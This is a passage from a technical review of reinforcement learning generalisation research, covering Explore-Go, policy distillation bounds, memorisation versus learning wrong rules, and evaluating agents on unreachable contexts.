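Agents trained on 200 contexts for 8 million steps and were then tested on 200 unreachable ones, with 20 seeds for each method. Explore-Go raised the scores of both DQN and PPO on unreachable contexts, although PPO's training score was lower with it. A considerable gap remained between training and test scores. In the group's later distillation study, PPO agents trained with Explore-Go scored 0.92 on their training contexts and 0.74 on new ones.

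Weltevrede and colleagues tuned the ordinary agents and reused those settings for Explore-Go. They chose only $K$ separately, picking 50 from three candidates. The exact value made little difference, but performance fell when $K$ was very small or very large. A small $K$ leaves the new start states too similar to the old ones, and a large $K$ leaves little of each episode for training.

The 8 million steps include the exploration phases. With $K = 50$, these phases average about 25 steps, roughly as long as a trained agent's own play, so a trained agent learns from about half of its steps. The improvement therefore can't come from more training data.

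#### Is accuracy the reason?

The amount of exploration can't be the only factor, since the agents with continuous exploration explored more than those with Explore-Go but did worse on unreachable contexts. The continuous-exploration agents' value error fell slowly and ended close to ordinary DQN's, well above Explore-Go's.

Weltevrede and colleagues also put the exploration steps back into Explore-Go's replay buffer. The value error rose and the unreachable score fell. This comparison is closer because the rest of the method stayed the same. But the buffer holds 500,000 transitions either way, so the exploration steps displaced some of the agent's own routes. The lower score may be partly due to the agent having fewer of these routes to learn from.

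Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments neither prove that coverage trades off against accuracy nor completely separate this effect from others. Explore-Go simultaneously changes which states the agent trains on, how often it sees them and how accurate its targets are. A cleaner experiment would keep the training states fixed and vary only the accuracy of the targets. Four Rooms is small enough that a program can compute the true values and then add errors of a chosen size.

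### Weaker evidence from other environments

In ViZDoom's My Way Home task, the agent sees a maze in first person and has to reach a green vest. The vest had four possible positions in training and 14 in testing. With Explore-Go, each training episode began with up to 200 exploration steps, out of a limit of 525, and the agent's memory of those steps was then reset so that it seemed to have started where they ended. Agents with and without Explore-Go had similar training scores, but those with it did significantly better in testing. This is useful evidence because the argument about reachable states assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, and here it sees only part of the maze at a time. However, if the test positions included the four from training, some of the test episodes were reachable.

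The results on simulated robots were mixed. Weltevrede and colleagues used two tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, Finger Turn Easy and Reacher Easy, in which the robot has to bring part of its body to a target. Random actions were enough for the exploration phase.

| What the agent receives | Training contexts | Seeds | Effect of Explore-Go on the test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short list of numbers describing the state | 5 | 30 | Slight advantage, of doubtful significance |
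| Images | 30 | 10 | Significant improvement in Finger Turn Easy, less clear in Reacher Easy |

The larger effect with images fits the augmentation argument, since an image contains more irrelevant details that a network could learn to rely on than a short list of numbers. The image-based agents already trained on randomly cropped images, so in Finger Turn Easy exploration added a benefit that ordinary augmentation had not provided. But the two experiments also differed in the learning algorithm and the number of training contexts, so the kind of input may not explain the difference.

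The weakest results come from Procgen, in the 2024 version. Weltevrede and colleagues trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 games, with five seeds and up to 200 exploration steps per episode. Explore-Go did not significantly change the test score in 11 games. It seemed to help in Bigfish, Plunder and StarPilot, and it may have done slightly worse than ordinary PPO in Chaser and Ninja.

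In the three games where exploration seemed to help, other objects move on their own, so the agent can end up in a very different state without moving much. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore suspect that their exploration agent was poor at finding new states. It received a bonus for unfamiliar observations, a standard method that can work badly when every level is different. If they are right, most of the Procgen games did not properly test the augmentation argument, because the agents never got the variety it requires. The 2026 paper reports no Procgen results. Most of its tasks involve reaching a particular place or position, and it leaves other kinds of goal to future work.

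### Copying a policy into new networks

Policy distillation, in which student networks copy a trained teacher, comes closer to separating the choice of training states from the accuracy of the targets. In the Four Rooms experiments of Weltevrede and colleagues in 2025, each student minimised

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in D} \big\lVert \pi_{student}(\cdot \mid s) - \pi_{teacher}(\cdot \mid s) \big\rVert^2,$$

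where $D$ is a fixed set of $n$ states and $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ is the list of action probabilities in state $s$. There is no bootstrapping, because the targets come straight from the teacher.

Weltevrede and colleagues trained 20 teachers with PPO and Explore-Go. For each teacher they collected three datasets of 500,000 states, all from the 200 training contexts:

| Dataset | Source of the states |
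|---|---|
| Teacher | The teacher's play from the original start states |
| Explore-Go | The teacher's play after up to 50 exploration steps, which the dataset leaves out |
| Mixed | Half from the teacher's play, half from an agent that only explores |

They also averaged the outputs of ten students to form an ensemble. On the training contexts, ensembles from all three datasets scored 0.92, the same as the teachers. Students from the Explore-Go and Mixed datasets did better on new contexts, but this difference was not visible in the training scores.

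The Mixed dataset is also a test of accuracy. Students benefited from its variety when they copied the teacher's probabilities, but not when they copied the recorded actions, half of which came from the exploring agent. An ensemble that copied the actions still scored 0.91 on the training contexts, so its weakness was visible only on new ones.

The trade-off between coverage and accuracy would predict this, since the same states helped when the targets were good and hurt when they were bad. This doesn't prove that the trade-off explains the DQN results, because taking half the answers from an agent that ignores the goal is a much cruder fault than a small value error. The two kinds of student were also trained with different loss functions and for different lengths of time.

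#### A bound based on symmetry

The distillation paper also proves a limit on how much return the students can lose in new contexts. The proof applies to environments with a particular kind of symmetry, such as one with a simulated robot arm. The arm's shoulder sits somewhere on a circle around a goal, and its hand has to reach the goal. Rotating the whole scene around the goal doesn't change the best joint movements. The agent can't move its shoulder, so a context with a new shoulder position is unreachable.

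Let $G$ be the set of all rotations and $B$ the smaller set that the training contexts cover, such as the four quarter turns. In mathematical terms, $G$ is a group and $B$ is a subgroup. The quantity $\kappa$ measures how far a rotation can be from the nearest one in training:

$$\kappa = \max_{g \in G} \min_{b \in B} \lVert \psi(g) - \psi(b) \rVert,$$

where $\psi(g)$ is the matrix that applies rotation $g$ to a state. With $m$ evenly spaced shoulder positions, this works out as $\kappa = 2\sin(90^\circ/m)$, so it shrinks as positions are added.

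For an ensemble of $N$ students, the theorem gives, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$,

$$J^* - J_N \;\le\; \frac{L_R}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi)\big)} \left( \kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2(\epsilon)}{\sqrt{N}} \right).$$

$J^*$ is the best possible test return and $J_N$ is the ensemble's test return. The constants $L_R$, $L_T$ and $L_\pi$ limit how sharply the reward, the next state and the students' actions can change. $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend mainly on the network and the data.

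The proof has three steps:

1. An infinitely large ensemble matches the teacher in every training state. An existing result on very wide networks limits how much its output can change when someone rotates the state. A test state is a rotated training state with the same best action, so the ensemble's action there is wrong by at most an amount proportional to $\kappa$.
2. An ensemble of $N$ students differs from the infinite one by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, as with any average of $N$ random samples.
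3. If the environment is smooth, small errors in the actions cause only a small loss of return.

More training rotations shrink the first term in the brackets, and more students shrink the second.

The bound relies on strict assumptions. The networks must be infinitely wide and output a single number, the teacher must be optimal in the training contexts, and the students must train on every state that the teacher meets there. The bound also requires $\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi) < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_T = 1$, $L_\pi$ would have to be below about 0.01, so the students' actions could hardly depend on the state. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that even when all the assumptions hold, the bound may be too loose to be informative.

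Four Rooms doesn't satisfy most of these assumptions. Rotating the whole grid by a quarter turn leaves the best action unchanged, but a typical new layout isn't a rotated copy of a training layout. The theorem therefore can't explain the Four Rooms results by itself, although they are consistent with its two practical lessons of using varied states and averaging several students.

#### Tests on the robot arm

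The arm experiments used ordinary networks, so they don't meet all the assumptions either. In the simplest version, the arm always started in the same pose relative to the goal. These are the average returns of single students over 20 seeds, together with the value of $\kappa$ from the formula above (returns can exceed 1 because the arm also earns small rewards for getting closer to the goal):

| Shoulder positions in training | $\kappa$ | Training return | Test return |
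|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

With four shoulder positions, averaging ten students raised the test return from 0.78 to 0.86, and averaging a hundred raised it to 0.98. The training return stayed at 1.17.

Each new shoulder position is a new training context, so the table doesn't show the effect of exploration. The harder version of the task is more informative because each of its four training contexts has its own starting pose, and the agent can reach other poses by moving its arm.

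Weltevrede and colleagues raised the test return from 0.39 to 0.49 by adding random poses. They also tried 12 extra starts that combined each shoulder position with the poses from the other three contexts. This completed the set of quarter turns, but the test return was no higher, at 0.48, so the extra states didn't have to match the symmetry in the theorem to help.

The students' test returns were still less than half their training returns, which were between 1.11 and 1.20. Their teacher had trained on the full range of contexts and was close to optimal, so poor targets are unlikely to explain the remaining gap. A more likely cause is that the students had still seen only four shoulder positions, and more exploration could not have shown them any others.

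## Does a low score on unreachable states show that an agent memorised its layouts?

An agent that has memorised its training layouts will do badly on new ones, but an agent can also do badly on them for other reasons, so the two test scores have to be read together. The table assumes that the agent does well on its training contexts.

| Reachable score | Unreachable score | What the scores support |
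|---|---|---|
| High | High | The agent carries what it learned over to new layouts and goals. A table with a separate entry for each state could not do this. |
| High | Low | The agent's skill depends on something about its training layouts or goals. It may have memorised them, but other explanations also fit. |
| Low | High | This would be odd. The reachable contexts may be harder, or the agent may rely on routines that fail when it leaves its usual routes in a familiar layout. |
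| Low | Low | The agent has learned little beyond its usual routes. |

Researchers most often read the second row as proof of memorising. This reading is certainly right in one experiment. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents in grid-world mazes containing objects to collect and objects to avoid. In some runs they flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half and kept the result fixed for that maze. An object's appearance then gave no clue to its value, so an agent could do well only by remembering each maze.

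Agents trained on 1,000 such mazes scored 2.0 in training and about −0.1 on ordinary test mazes. In a similar check, Zhang and colleagues started agents at random points in their training mazes, which is close to a test on reachable states. Scores stayed high even for agents that did badly on new mazes.

But these agents' training score proves that they memorised, since the mazes had no rule to learn, and the low test score adds no further evidence. The same kind of network, trained on ten ordinary mazes, scored almost the same: 2.1 in training and −0.1 in testing. The ordinary mazes did have a rule to learn, so the scores alone don't show whether the agent memorised the ten mazes or learned a wrong rule that happened to fit them.

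### Are the new layouts harder?

Matching route lengths removes one source of difficulty, but a new layout can be hard in other ways. For example, it may require a detour through three doorways when hardly any training layout did.

Training a second agent for comparison can help to settle whether a low score shows memorisation. Witty and colleagues trained their benchmark agents on the altered games. Such an agent shows that the altered games can be learned, but it may have memorised them. A better control is an agent trained on a huge number of other layouts and none of the test layouts.

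Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, included a control of this kind for CoinRun, a platform game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. Agents trained on only 100 levels solved 66.6 per cent of the test levels. Agents with the same network and the same amount of training, but a new level in every episode (about two million in all), solved 98.3 per cent, so the test levels were not too hard for the network.

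### When the training contexts don't settle the rule

A learner can also fail because its training contexts fit several different rules. On the cross with coloured backgrounds, for example, both colour and position predicted the best move along the usual routes. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that with limited training contexts, even an ideal learner would remain unsure which environment it was in, and that the best policy in training may be a poor choice for the test.

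Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map, which always identifies the right enclosure if the robot reads it correctly. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so it learns to rely on maps and ignore the windows. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it misreads more than 5 per cent of them, it would do better using the windows.

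The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the task is fully observed. The robot's uncertainty is about how to read new maps, because many ways of reading a map give the same results on the training zoos but different results elsewhere.

Ghosh and colleagues express this as a probability distribution. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the evidence from the training contexts, and let $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$ be the probability, given that evidence, that the true environment is $\mathcal{M}$. Each candidate $\mathcal{M}$ is a complete environment that covers all the contexts, including the ones the agent has never met. If the starting assumptions behind these probabilities are sound, a policy's expected test return is its average over the candidates:

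$$J_{test}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big].$$

It is as if someone drew a candidate at the start of each test episode without telling the agent which one. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a decision process in which part of the state is hidden, and "epistemic" means the hidden part is something the agent doesn't know about the environment.

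A policy that is optimal in one candidate environment can provably have an arbitrarily low expected return across all the candidates, compared with the policy that is best on average. The policy that is best on average may even take actions that are not optimal in any candidate, as when the zookeeper looks through the windows.

#### Repeating the same mistake

A guessing game demonstrates the problem. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to name it. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. A DQN agent learned to name the training pictures, but when it was wrong about a new picture, it repeated the same wrong answer. Two altered versions had the same training score but did better in testing. One guessed at random after a mistake, and the other worked through the remaining answers in order of confidence.

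Say that the agent is 90 per cent sure a picture shows a shirt, thinks it is otherwise a coat, and has 100 guesses. If it always says "shirt", it loses an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 points. If it says "shirt" and then "coat", it loses only 0.1. An agent that can't remember its last guess does best by choosing at random. If $p_y$ is the probability that answer $y$ is right and $q_y$ is the probability of guessing it, the expected number of wrong guesses, ignoring the limit, is

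$$\sum_y p_y\left(\frac{1}{q_y} - 1\right),$$

which is smallest when $q_y$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_y}$. In this example the agent should say "shirt" 75 per cent of the time, and it then loses 0.6 points on average.

A greedy agent in Four Rooms can get stuck after choosing the wrong action in a single state of a new layout. Its success rate for that context is then zero, as it would be for an agent that had learned nothing useful about the layout. An evaluator can replay the failed episodes with a few random actions mixed in and compare the success rate with a purely random agent's. If most of the failures disappear while the random agent still does badly, the original agent had learned the right actions for most of the route.

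Ghosh and colleagues show that adding randomness everywhere can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent should be in each state. Their method, LEEP, trains four PPO agents on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four agents gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

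With 200 training levels per game, LEEP did better than PPO on the test levels of three Procgen games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and about as well in Bigfish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's test return fell during training until it was below that of the untrained agent, a drop that LEEP avoided.

PPO's result is hard to explain by memorising alone. An agent that had memorised its 50 mazes and still moved at random everywhere else would have done no worse than at the start of training. PPO must have changed its behaviour in the new mazes too, either by applying a wrong rule or by consistently favouring some moves without good reason.

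### How many layouts does an agent need?

An agent trained on very few layouts may have had no realistic chance of learning the general rule. In an extreme case described in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on a single level of a Zelda-like game came close to the maximum score there, but often scored below a random agent on other levels. The paper concludes that they were prone to memorisation. They had clearly overfitted, but with only one training level, we can't tell whether they memorised a route or learned a rule that only works on that level.

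Zhang and colleagues and Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of training levels systematically. These are test scores for agents with convolutional networks:

| Training levels | Object mazes (best possible 2.1) | CoinRun levels solved | Random mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.1 | | |
| 100 | 1.2 | 66.6% | |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 84.8% | 68.1% |
| 4,000 | | 95.9% | 77.8% |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | | |
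| 16,000 | | 97.8% | 87.5% |
| 64,000 | | | 97.7% |
| 128,000 | | | 99.1% |

The training scores changed far less. They were 2.1 throughout for the object mazes, at least 97 per cent for CoinRun and at least 92 per cent for the random mazes. The object-maze scores are averages over the three agents with the best training scores, so a typical agent may have done worse.

The random mazes, from Cobbe and colleagues, are between 3 and 25 cells across, and the agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch around it. The smallest mazes have so few possible layouts that a large training set will include many of the test mazes, which makes those states reachable. Large mazes practically never repeat, so this overlap can explain only a small part of the rise from 68 to 99 per cent.

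The learning algorithm generalises when it has enough mazes, so a low score after training on 1,000 mazes doesn't mean that the algorithm can only memorise. The agent trained on 1,000 mazes may still have memorised them, because having too few layouts might lead an agent to memorise them or to learn a wrong rule.

#### A clue in the training score

How the training score changes as levels are added is better evidence. Memorising gets harder with more levels. In Zhang and colleagues' mazes with random rewards, the training reward fell from 2.1 with 100 levels to 1.2 with 10,000. If an agent is learning a general rule, more levels can make training easier, because practice on one level helps with the next.

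Both effects seem to appear in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with several coins and moving monsters. Cobbe and colleagues' agents scored 14.0 on their training levels when trained on 100 levels, 10.4 with 1,600, and 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Their test scores were 2.2, 8.9 and 15.9. The fall and recovery in the training score suggest that the agents relied on remembering levels when there were few, and on skills that carried over between levels when there were many. Cobbe and colleagues explain the recovery similarly, and add that a large training set contains easy levels that prepare the agent for harder ones.

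*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, reports the same upturn in many of its games. Its agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

#### More layouts are not the only remedy

The number of training levels an agent needs to generalise also depends on its network and training method. After training on 1,000 CoinRun levels, an older, simpler network solved 72.5 per cent of the test levels, while the network in the table solved 84.8 per cent. In Four Rooms, Weltevrede and colleagues' agents scored higher on unreachable contexts when trained with Explore-Go on the same 200 training contexts.

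A recent experiment on goals suggests that an agent may also have learned more than its score reflects. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) uses an 11 by 11 version of Four Rooms with fixed walls. Agents learned Q-values for a varying number of training goals, and a separate program used those values to work out where each action leads. This is possible because, in the Bellman equation, the value of an action depends on the state that follows. A planner can use the resulting world model, which predicts what each action will do, to find routes to new goals.

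When moves were deterministic, a single training goal was enough to recover the world model exactly. So an agent that fails to reach a new goal may still have all the information it needs to get there. The walls never changed, so the experiment doesn't show how many layouts an agent needs.

### Finding the way to the wrong place

A success rate does not distinguish an agent that wanders aimlessly from one that walks efficiently to the wrong cell. Langosco and colleagues showed the second kind of failure in a 2022 maze experiment. The agent, a mouse, had to find a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top-right corner during training. When they put the cheese elsewhere for the test, the mouse still tended to go to the corner.

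*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a later study of these agents, describes the training of 15 networks. Network $n$ trained with the cheese on a random free tile within the top-right $n$ by $n$ squares, so the cheese's position was fixed for the first network and varied over a larger area for each one after it. Each network trained with PPO on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps.

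Training never put the cheese in the bottom left, and the mouse can't move it, so mazes with cheese there are unreachable. The mouse would score low on them, even though it had found its way through a maze it had never seen. The low score would come from learning the wrong goal, not from memorising a layout.

An evaluator can detect this by recording where the agent goes as well as whether it succeeds, or by varying the walls and the goal separately. An agent that always heads for the usual goal area will do well in new layouts if the goal is in that area, and badly if it isn't. An agent that has memorised its layouts will do badly in both cases.

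An agent is more likely to learn to visit particular places, instead of finding the goal, when the training goals are close together. In Weltevrede and colleagues' Four Rooms experiments with 200 training contexts, the training and test goals come from the same distribution, so no single corner is a good guess. The ViZDoom agents trained with only four vest positions, and some may have learned to visit those four places. Weltevrede and colleagues describe the positions as evenly spread out, which makes the problem less severe than when the cheese is always in one corner.

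### Unreachable does not mean unfamiliar

A high score on unreachable contexts also needs careful interpretation, because a state the agent could never have reached may look almost the same as one it encountered often in training. When a doorway moves by one cell in the 9 by 9 Four Rooms grid, only two of the 81 cells change. Every state in the new layout is unreachable, but the best action is often the same as before.

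An agent that can only walk to a goal in its own room doesn't need to know where the doorways are. If the agent and the goal start in random room cells, they share a room in 8 out of 35 cases, so this agent would succeed in about 23 per cent of unreachable contexts. An evaluator should compare a low score with this figure as well as with a random agent's score.

In some mazes, an agent can succeed from any state by following a few local rules. Cobbe and colleagues generated their random mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which in its standard form produces mazes without loops. In such a maze, an agent that always follows the wall on its right will eventually pass through every cell. It needs to know only which neighbouring cells are open and which way it last moved, so its policy would fit in a small table. Given enough time, it would get a perfect score on both parts of the test without learning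 anything about any particular maze.

#### Four rooms, three ways of describing them

Mesbah and Wu (2026) show in *Before We Adapt* how much depends on what the agent observes. They trained world models in one room of a Four Rooms environment and tested them in the other three without further training. Each room is 13 cells across, and the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. They used Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, training each for 100,000 steps with six seeds.

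The three test rooms are equally new, but they overlap with the training room to different degrees. In two of them, one of the agent's coordinates stays in a familiar range while the other moves outside it. In the third, both coordinates are outside the training range. Mesbah and Wu compared three kinds of observation:

| Observation | What it contains | Prediction error in new rooms |
|---|---|---|
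| Position and direction (4 numbers) | The agent's coordinates on the whole map and the way it faces | Rises, especially in the room with no familiar coordinates |
| Distance (6 numbers) | The way it faces and its distance to the nearest obstacle or wall on each of four sides | Much more stable |
| Combined (8 numbers) | Everything in the other two | In between |

They measured the change in error as

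$$G = \log_{10}\frac{E_{new}}{E_{train}},$$

where $E_{train}$ is the model's average error in its training room. A value of 1 means that the error is ten times as large.

The new rooms differ from the training room in both their position and their layout, so Mesbah and Wu also tested exact copies of the training room moved 26 or 39 cells along the map. With coordinates as input, the models' predictions got worse as the copy moved further away. Each coordinate was scaled to a range that covers 156 cells, and the models had seen only the twelfth of it that the training room takes up.

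If the agent's input is distances, the moved room produces exactly the same observations as the original. A lookup table of those observations would predict what happens in the moved room as well as it did in the training room. The moved room is unreachable if the state includes the agent's coordinates on the map, but not if the state is only the distances the agent observes.

Mesbah and Wu call the distance observation an optimistic reference because they chose it to be insensitive to such moves. They measured errors in predicting a single step, so their results don't show how often an agent would reach its goal. Still, the same room can be completely unfamiliar or indistinguishable from the training room, depending on four or six input numbers. It would therefore be useful to report what share of the agent's observations in each unreachable context could also have occurred in training.

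### Testing an agent without its training records

Witty and colleagues argue that the difference between off-policy and unreachable states is especially important when a company supplies a trained agent without any record of its training episodes.

An agent may do well in off-policy states because it practised in them during exploration, and the evaluator can't check whether it did. The evaluator also has to bring the agent into these states, usually by letting a person or another agent play first. Witty and colleagues warn that it can be hard to measure whether that player behaves differently from the agent being tested.

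Unreachable states avoid both problems. An evaluator who knows the environment's rules and every training start state can be sure that no amount of exploration could have taken the agent to them. However, producing such states usually requires modifying the simulator.

#### When the training contexts are unknown

An evaluator who doesn't know which contexts the agent trained on can't be sure which states were unreachable, because reachability depends on where training began. A layout that seems new to the evaluator may have been used in training. In a small grid, most random test contexts are reachable if the training set is large enough, so a high test score could come entirely from practice.

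A larger environment gives some protection. CoinRun has $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, level seeds. Cobbe and colleagues' agents with an unlimited supply of levels encountered only about two million, so a randomly chosen test seed had about a 0.05 per cent chance of having appeared in training. An evaluator can therefore draw new levels after the developer has handed over the agent. These levels have to stay private, because a developer who saw them could train the next version on them.

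A list of training contexts can also be incomplete. Some developers use domain randomisation, which varies the environment during training, for example by changing its colours or physics. Weltevrede and colleagues point out that this often adds contexts that would otherwise have been unreachable. The list has to include these contexts, as well as any from earlier training of part of the network in another version of the game.

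Even without the list, a low score in ordinary layouts shows that the agent can't handle them, whether or not it trained on them. But the evaluator can no longer tell whether the agent failed to generalise or failed to learn its training layouts.

In a small grid, the evaluator might try to guarantee that test layouts are new to the agent by building ones that the standard generator never produces, such as a wall with two doorways. The agent can't have trained on these if its developer used only the standard generator. However, they fall outside the training distribution, so the agent could fail on them even if it had learned a rule that works in every standard layout.
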